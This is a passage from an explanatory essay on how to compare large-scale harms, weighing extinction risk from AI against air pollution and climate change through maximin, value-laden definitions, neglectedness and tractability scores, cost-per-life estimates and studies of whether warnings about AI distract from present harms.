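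Maximin is a poor way to rank dangers. If extinction is the worst case for AI, mirror bacteria and climate change, maximin ranks them equally. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic might separate them, but judging what is realistic requires at least a rough idea of the probability. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many uncertain catastrophes alongside very bad harms with up to a 90% chance of happening. If it followed maximin, it could spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for the likelier harms. Air pollution, which is already killing people, would be neglected in the same way.

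Refusing to compare the harms leaves the choice to someone else, as RAND's separate assessments do. A government that says the harms from AI and pollution can't be compared still has to pass a budget, and it may repeat last year's spending or follow public concern.

### Who chooses the values

Every method so far requires someone to decide what counts as a loss. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that existential risk researchers have made that decision for everyone else. They call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and say it rests on three beliefs: that people should explore becoming enhanced, posthuman beings, that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being, and that the far future matters most.

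The 2024 book version of *Democratising Risk* shows how values can enter a definition of existential risk. Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, defined it partly as a failure to reach advanced technology. By that definition, a human race that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if nuclear war had killed everyone. Many people would not put those two futures in the same category.

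Cremer and Kemp also think the field's methods favour speculative dangers. Someone looking for a threat that could kill everyone can tell a more complete story about AI than about climate change, because there is little evidence to contradict it. Climate researchers have far more data, which limit what they can plausibly claim. This is a good reason to check how AI reached the top of a list, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Scientists' warning about mirror bacteria was reasonable even though they had no data on living ones.

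Other fields have the same problem with values. *Limits of Environmental Risk Assessment* concludes that quantifying environmental risks requires simplifying assumptions that involve values. The choice to count healthy years instead of deaths is one example. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects that scientists chosen by the heads of experimental facilities were using their personal standards to decide what chance of catastrophe was acceptable.

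Gebru and Torres make a harsher criticism of seven overlapping outlooks, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL. According to DAIR's summary, they claim that the values behind much of the drive to build general-purpose AI come from twentieth-century eugenics, and that the racism and other prejudices of eugenics persist in the movement. They conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks and develop safety protocols for them. Many people who fear extinction from AI could support these recommendations for a different reason.

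A longtermist's estimate of AI risk could be accurate even if critics are right about the history of longtermism. Shulman and Thornley argue for spending to prevent catastrophes without counting future generations, so rejecting longtermism wouldn't answer their argument.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan replies that the real disagreement is about facts. People who expect AI to threaten extinction within 30 years worry about AI, while people who don't expect this worry more about climate change. Brennan adds that concern for future people is also a reason to act on climate change, since most of its victims have not been born yet.

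The ranking depends a great deal on facts, but it also depends on whether we count future lives, so Brennan goes too far in saying that philosophy doesn't really enter into it. Suppose the chance of extinction is 0.38% from AI and 0.1% from climate change, and that Bressler's estimate of 83 million deaths from heat and cold is right. If we count only a population the size of today's, climate change has about 91 million expected deaths and AI has 31 million. Adding 150 billion future lives reverses the order without changing any of these estimates, because AI's total rises to about 600 million and that of climate change to about 240 million.

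Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to debate and approve policies on existential risk. The Wingspread statement likewise calls for an open, democratic process that includes the people who might be affected. Organisers can apply this to a ranking by letting participants choose the weights, as in the Carnegie Mellon method. This answers much of the complaint about imposed values, though people not yet born can't take part.

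An assembly is better placed to decide how much future lives should count than to work out whether an AI system would seek power. Cremer and Kemp are more optimistic, citing theoretical work and computer simulations in which diverse groups did better than more uniform groups of abler problem-solvers. This is weak evidence that diversity would help in forecasting extinction, where nobody can check the answer and months of debate between experts and superforecasters barely narrowed their disagreement.

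They also warn that fear of extinction could justify surveillance and emergency powers. In the United States, the nuclear threat helped give one person sole power to launch a nuclear attack. Even a danger that deserves to rank first could prompt a response that makes people less safe, which is a strong reason to assess each proposed remedy separately.

### When one ranking is not enough

Unequal distribution alone doesn't rule out a single ranking, but it requires additional figures and sometimes a separate ranking for the people at greatest risk. A single ranking fails when the plausible probabilities fall on both sides of the break-even point, or when people disagree about values and the order depends on which values are used. Harms can still be ranked by size when someone has a duty to redress them, but a low rank doesn't excuse anyone from that duty.

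Shrader-Frechette proposed that analysts repeat an assessment with different ethical weights, so that people can see which conclusions depend on them. For air pollution and extinction from AI by 2100, the result would look something like this:

| What decides the order | If the chance of extinction is 0.38% | If it is 3% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, counting today's population | Pollution first | Pollution first | AI first |
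| The same, plus 150 billion future lives | AI first, narrowly | AI first | AI first |
| The worst possible outcome | AI first | AI first | AI first |
| Redress for deaths already caused | Pollution first | Pollution first | Pollution first |

No column has the same danger first in every row, so no single ranking of the two dangers would suit every purpose. For xenobots confined to a dish, however, pollution comes first in every row, so one ranking is enough.

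## From the larger harm to the use of money and attention

The last step of a risk-ranking argument goes from "this harm is larger" to "this harm should come first". It can fail even when everyone agrees on the sizes. Take two invented harms:

| Harm | Deaths a year | Spending a year | Deaths prevented if spending doubled | Deaths prevented by an extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | $5 billion | 10% | 20 |
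| B | 10,000 | $10 million | 10% | 100 |

Harm A kills 100 times as many people, but an extra $1 million spent against harm B prevents five times as many deaths as it would against harm A. Economists call the effect of the next dollar its marginal value. A harm's total size still limits how much money can usefully be spent on it. Even if the cost of preventing each death never rose, preventing every death from harm B would cost only $100 million a year, so a donor with billions would soon have to turn to harm A.

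### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Donors who can't measure marginal value directly often estimate it from three factors. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created the framework, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a version with numbers. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on careers. It defines the factors like this:

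- Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do.
- Neglectedness depends on how much money or labour already goes to the problem. The less there is, the more neglected it is.
- Tractability, or "solvability", is the share of the problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the effort.

Multiplied together, they give the marginal value:

good done per extra dollar = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share solved / percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources / extra dollar)

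For harm B, doubling the spending costs $10 million and prevents 10% of 10,000 deaths. That is 1,000 deaths, or 100 per $1 million.

The formula includes neglectedness because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money usually achieves less. Immunising children, for example, is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pay for much of it.

80,000 Hours warns that the way people define a problem can change how promising it looks. "Combating malaria" will look better than "global health", because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. In an extreme case, one poor woman who receives no aid could be defined as a completely neglected problem, although helping her may do no more good than helping her neighbour.

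Some critics think the framework is redundant because the middle terms of the formula cancel, so anyone who knows all three factors already knows the good done per dollar and could have estimated it directly. Defenders reply that the parts can be easier to judge than the whole. Few people could say what $1,000 of research on AI safety achieves, but some might have a view on what doubling the field would do.

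*Against neglectedness* argues that a lack of funding is a poor guide when work does little good until it is complete, as with a vaccine. If making advanced AI safe is like that, a small field might need far more money before any of it helped. The essay also argues that neglectedness doesn't show how steeply returns diminish. And a problem may be neglected because capable people looked at it and found nothing useful to do, which is why 80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only when the reasons for it are bad.

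### What donors spend

Foundations gave $125.8 million to outdoor air quality in 2023, just 2% more than the year before, according to *Regions with Worst Air Pollution Receive Least Amount of Philanthropic Support* (Samantaroy, 2026). That is about $25 for each person who dies from outdoor air pollution in a year. The figures come from Clean Air Fund's *Philanthropic Foundation Funding for Clean Air 2026* (2026), which puts the total for 2019 to 2023 at $478 million, less than 0.1% of philanthropic giving worldwide.

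Climate change gets far more money. Foundations gave $6 billion to limit it in 2024, 30% more than in 2023 (Menon and Dooley, *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*, 2026). Gifts from individuals raise the total to between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion, or about 2.1% of all giving (ClimateWorks, *Funding trends 2026*, 2026).

Current spending on AI safety is harder to estimate. In 2022 the researcher Benjamin Hilton estimated that about $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020. The field has grown since then, and any new total would depend on whether it included what AI companies spend on their safety staff.

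These sums can mislead, because foundations pay for only a small part of the work. According to Mail & Guardian, Clean Air Fund's *The State of Global Air Quality Funding 2025* (2025) shows that $9.5 billion of international development money went to projects that prolong the use of fossil fuels, more than 2.5 times the amount for clean air. Development money for clean air was therefore less than $3.8 billion, which could still be 30 times what foundations gave. Climate donors also pay for cleaner air when they help close a coal-fired power station, even if nobody records the grant under air quality.

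Clean-air philanthropy is not distributed in proportion to harm. North America received 35% of the funding between 2019 and 2023 and Africa about 1%, although Africa has twice as many people and more than twice the pollution. This suggests that Africa is neglected, but not that every extra dollar would do more there. Menon, discussing climate grants, mentions a shortage of organisations ready to receive money and the cost of complying with rules across borders.

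### Filling in the framework

80,000 Hours turns each factor into a score, in which two extra points mean ten times as much. Adding the scores is then the same as multiplying the factors. Outdoor particles cost 124 million healthy years a year, and the two estimates for AI here are the superforecasters' 0.38% and the tournament experts' 3% chance of extinction by 2100:

| | Outdoor air pollution | Extinction from AI |
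|---|---|---|
| Scale | 12.2 | 13.2 to 15.0 |
| Neglectedness, by the spending above | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Total without tractability | 18.0 | 19.8 to 21.6 |

AI scores 1.8 to 3.6 points higher. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a gap of four points and considers three or less a close call. If spending on AI safety is now ten times Hilton's figure, the gap shrinks by two points.

Much of AI's lead comes from how 80,000 Hours compares different kinds of benefit. It gives a one-time cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of extinction the same score as saving 100 million healthy years of life every year. It calls such comparisons extremely uncertain and says that in practice it judges scale by the effect on future generations. For people alive today, who have 40 healthy years left on average, the cut in extinction risk amounts to only about 328 million healthy years in total. Counting only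 those people, and 75 years of harm from pollution, would lower AI's score by about 2.7 points and bring it within a point of pollution's.

The table leaves out tractability, the factor that 80,000 Hours finds hardest to score. Its tractability scores run from 0 to 8, which represents a 10,000-fold difference, so including tractability could easily reverse the order.

### What the next dollar buys

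Researchers can estimate the cost of preventing a death through cleaner air. In 2011 the EPA estimated that rules under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act would cost $65 billion in 2020 and prevent 230,000 early deaths that year. That is about $280,000 per death prevented, a small fraction of the value American agencies assign to a statistical life.

This figure is an average, however, and the next measure may cost more. Later in 2011 the EPA estimated that limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power stations would cost $9.6 billion a year and prevent 4,200 to 11,000 deaths, mostly by reducing fine particles. That is $0.9 million to $2.3 million per death prevented. The agency later concluded that the real cost had been much lower than it forecast.

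Some measures may be far cheaper where the air is dirtier. Clean Air Fund cites a claim by EPIC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, that spending $4 million to $8 million a year on air-quality data could enable pollution cuts for nearly a billion people. The full cost would also include whatever governments and companies spent on the cuts themselves. EPIC runs the EPIC Air Quality Fund, which pays for such data work. The fund's *2025 Clean Air Investment Update* (2025) gives countries an "opportunity score" to guide donors and acknowledges that the score is imperfect.

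Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. Researchers can run experiments to test whether a technique makes an AI system misbehave less often, but they can't observe how much the technique lowers the chance of extinction.

At $280,000 per death prevented, $1 billion spent on clean air saves about 3,500 lives. To save as many in expectation, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 2.3 million.

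By the superforecasters' estimate, AI would cause far fewer expected deaths than air pollution. Yet if their 0.38% estimate is right, $1 billion spent on AI safety would need to remove only about one part in 9,000 of the risk to match these clean-air rules. Someone could therefore accept that pollution is the larger harm and still think the next $1 billion should go to AI safety.

AI safety spending has to reduce risk by more to match a cheaper way of saving lives. The best global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell. If they could spend another $1 billion equally well, the same sum spent on AI safety would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 41,000 to match them. That is 1/156 of the total risk the superforecasters estimated.

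These targets show what a donor would have to believe, but there is little evidence for or against it. Safety research might achieve nothing, or even add to the danger by making powerful systems easier to sell. The error in the estimated benefit could be many times larger than the target. Researchers disagree about how many deaths a given cut in air pollution prevents, but they can at least measure the cut.

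### When "others have it worse" matters

Pollution's death toll is not a measure of how dangerous a new machine is, though people often argue that "others have it worse" and that the machine is not worth worrying about because pollution kills millions. Whether the air became clean tomorrow or pollution killed twice as many people, the risk from xenobots in a dish or from a mirror bacterium would stay the same. Even a correct ranking shows only which danger is smaller, and the smaller danger can still be large, since a machine that killed a million people a year would rank below air pollution.

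The comparison is relevant when work on two dangers requires the same limited money or attention. A foundation with $10 million can't give all of it to both clean air and AI safety. A minister may have time for only one bill this year, and a graduate can usually take only one job. The case for working on either danger then depends partly on what else the money or time could do.

Many problems that supposedly compete for money and attention draw on few of the same resources. If a university's ethics committee spent less time on xenobots, its members would not use that time to close coal-fired power stations. AI companies and their customers would bear most of the cost of a rule requiring the companies to test their systems, and scrapping the rule wouldn't move that money into a clean-air budget. There is usually some overlap, though, because officials would need time to write and enforce the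 rule.

80,000 Hours also says that one person can work on only one or two problems, but a large group should probably spread out over several, partly because its members have different skills. Which problem the next person should work on then depends on how far the group's current distribution is from the ideal. Even if AI ranked first, that wouldn't be a reason for every air pollution specialist to retrain.

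### The distraction claim

Richards and colleagues think attention is in short supply. They write that making extinction from AI a global priority "seems likely to distract our attention" from bigger problems, including climate change. They argue that people take cues from each other about what to notice, so public debate concentrates on a few subjects. Rules written for superintelligence could also be poorly suited to present problems. Limits on the open release of AI models, for example, might make it harder to examine those models or to prevent monopolies.

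Someone who calls a topic a distraction is claiming that attention has moved to it and that the attention should have stayed where it was. Studies of attention can test only the first claim. A person who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone might welcome the same shift as a correction.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments that tested for such distraction in 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third recruited Americans, and the second equal numbers of Americans and Britons. Each group read five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how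 likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. In the first experiment, they also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points, though the third experiment gave only weak evidence of this increase. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

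The one sign of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third and largest experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its reported P-value implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4. A large drop in concern after reading a few headlines therefore looks unlikely.

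The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the result as confirmation that concerns about AI seldom compete. It notes that Hoes dismissed existential risk as "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, so any bias she had was probably against this result.

But the experiments did little to make participants choose between dangers. Someone rating dangers from 1 to 10 can give them all a 10, whereas a newspaper has to choose which stories go on its front page. The first two experiments also included a ranking task, which forces more of a choice, but the main article reports only the ratings. It also omits the answers to a question about the importance of other societal issues. The article therefore doesn't test the claim about climate change.

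### Worry about climate change

Psychologists have tested a similar idea for climate change, that people can worry only so much, so a new fear displaces an old one. Elke Weber helped to popularise this "finite pool of worry" in 2006, citing farmers in Argentina who became less worried about the climate as they grew more worried about politics.

The pandemic was a large test of whether a new threat reduces concern about an existing one. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that Covid-19 had reduced their concern about climate change. Participants rated climate change as the bigger threat. Surveying the same people twice can show whether they changed their minds, but something else could have raised their concern about the climate while Covid-19 lowered it.

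Attention seems easier to displace than worry. In a 2023 paper, Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues used surveys and Twitter posts from the pandemic to separate the two. As attention to Covid-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but people who worried more about one did not worry less about the other. Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen had found a similar shift in attention when unemployment rose in an American state. Google searches for "global warming" fell there and searches for "unemployment" rose. Support for climate policy also weakened, so a loss of attention may sometimes have political effects.

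Richards and colleagues could reasonably cite this research, since their argument is about attention, whereas Hoes and Gilardi measured something closer to worry. But the effect of talk about AI would probably be smaller, because a pandemic and a recession disrupt almost everyone's life and a debate about superintelligence does not.

### Money and legislative time

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* looks for signs of distraction outside the laboratory and concludes that the claim is "largely unsupported". It argues that attention to AI's immediate harms has not declined, and in some cases has grown, alongside talk of existential risk. After the burst of publicity about extinction in spring 2023, people also searched Google for most of the best-known critics of present AI harms at least as often as before. But ChatGPT had increased interest in almost everything to do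 with AI, so those critics might have drawn even more searches without the talk of extinction.

Grants show no early collapse either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Gebru's institute, DAIR, received $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in 2023. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Foundations take months to approve grants, though, so the August 2023 grant may have come too soon to reflect that spring's debate.

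Governments have differed in how much attention they give to speculative risks. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Days later, three of the four discussions of risk at the UK's AI Safety Summit were about the kinds of danger that people who fear catastrophe emphasise. The organisers said existing national and international processes were better suited to present harms. Whether this was a sensible division of labour or a distraction depends on whether it reduced the effort put into those processes.

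According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords report did not rule out catastrophe, but it called fears that advanced machines threaten human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

Warnings about extinction may also draw less public attention away from other harms than critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for campaign or policy groups, so they have practical experience of such messages but also a stake in how others campaign.

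A few officials and funders could redirect large sums without any change in public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would need to track the hours legislatures spend on each danger and the grants research councils award. They would also have to estimate what those figures would have been without talk of extinction, perhaps by comparing similar committees or funders that began discussing it at different times. For climate change and pollution, they would have to look well beyond AI policy, since an energy committee might lose the time and a public health budget the money.
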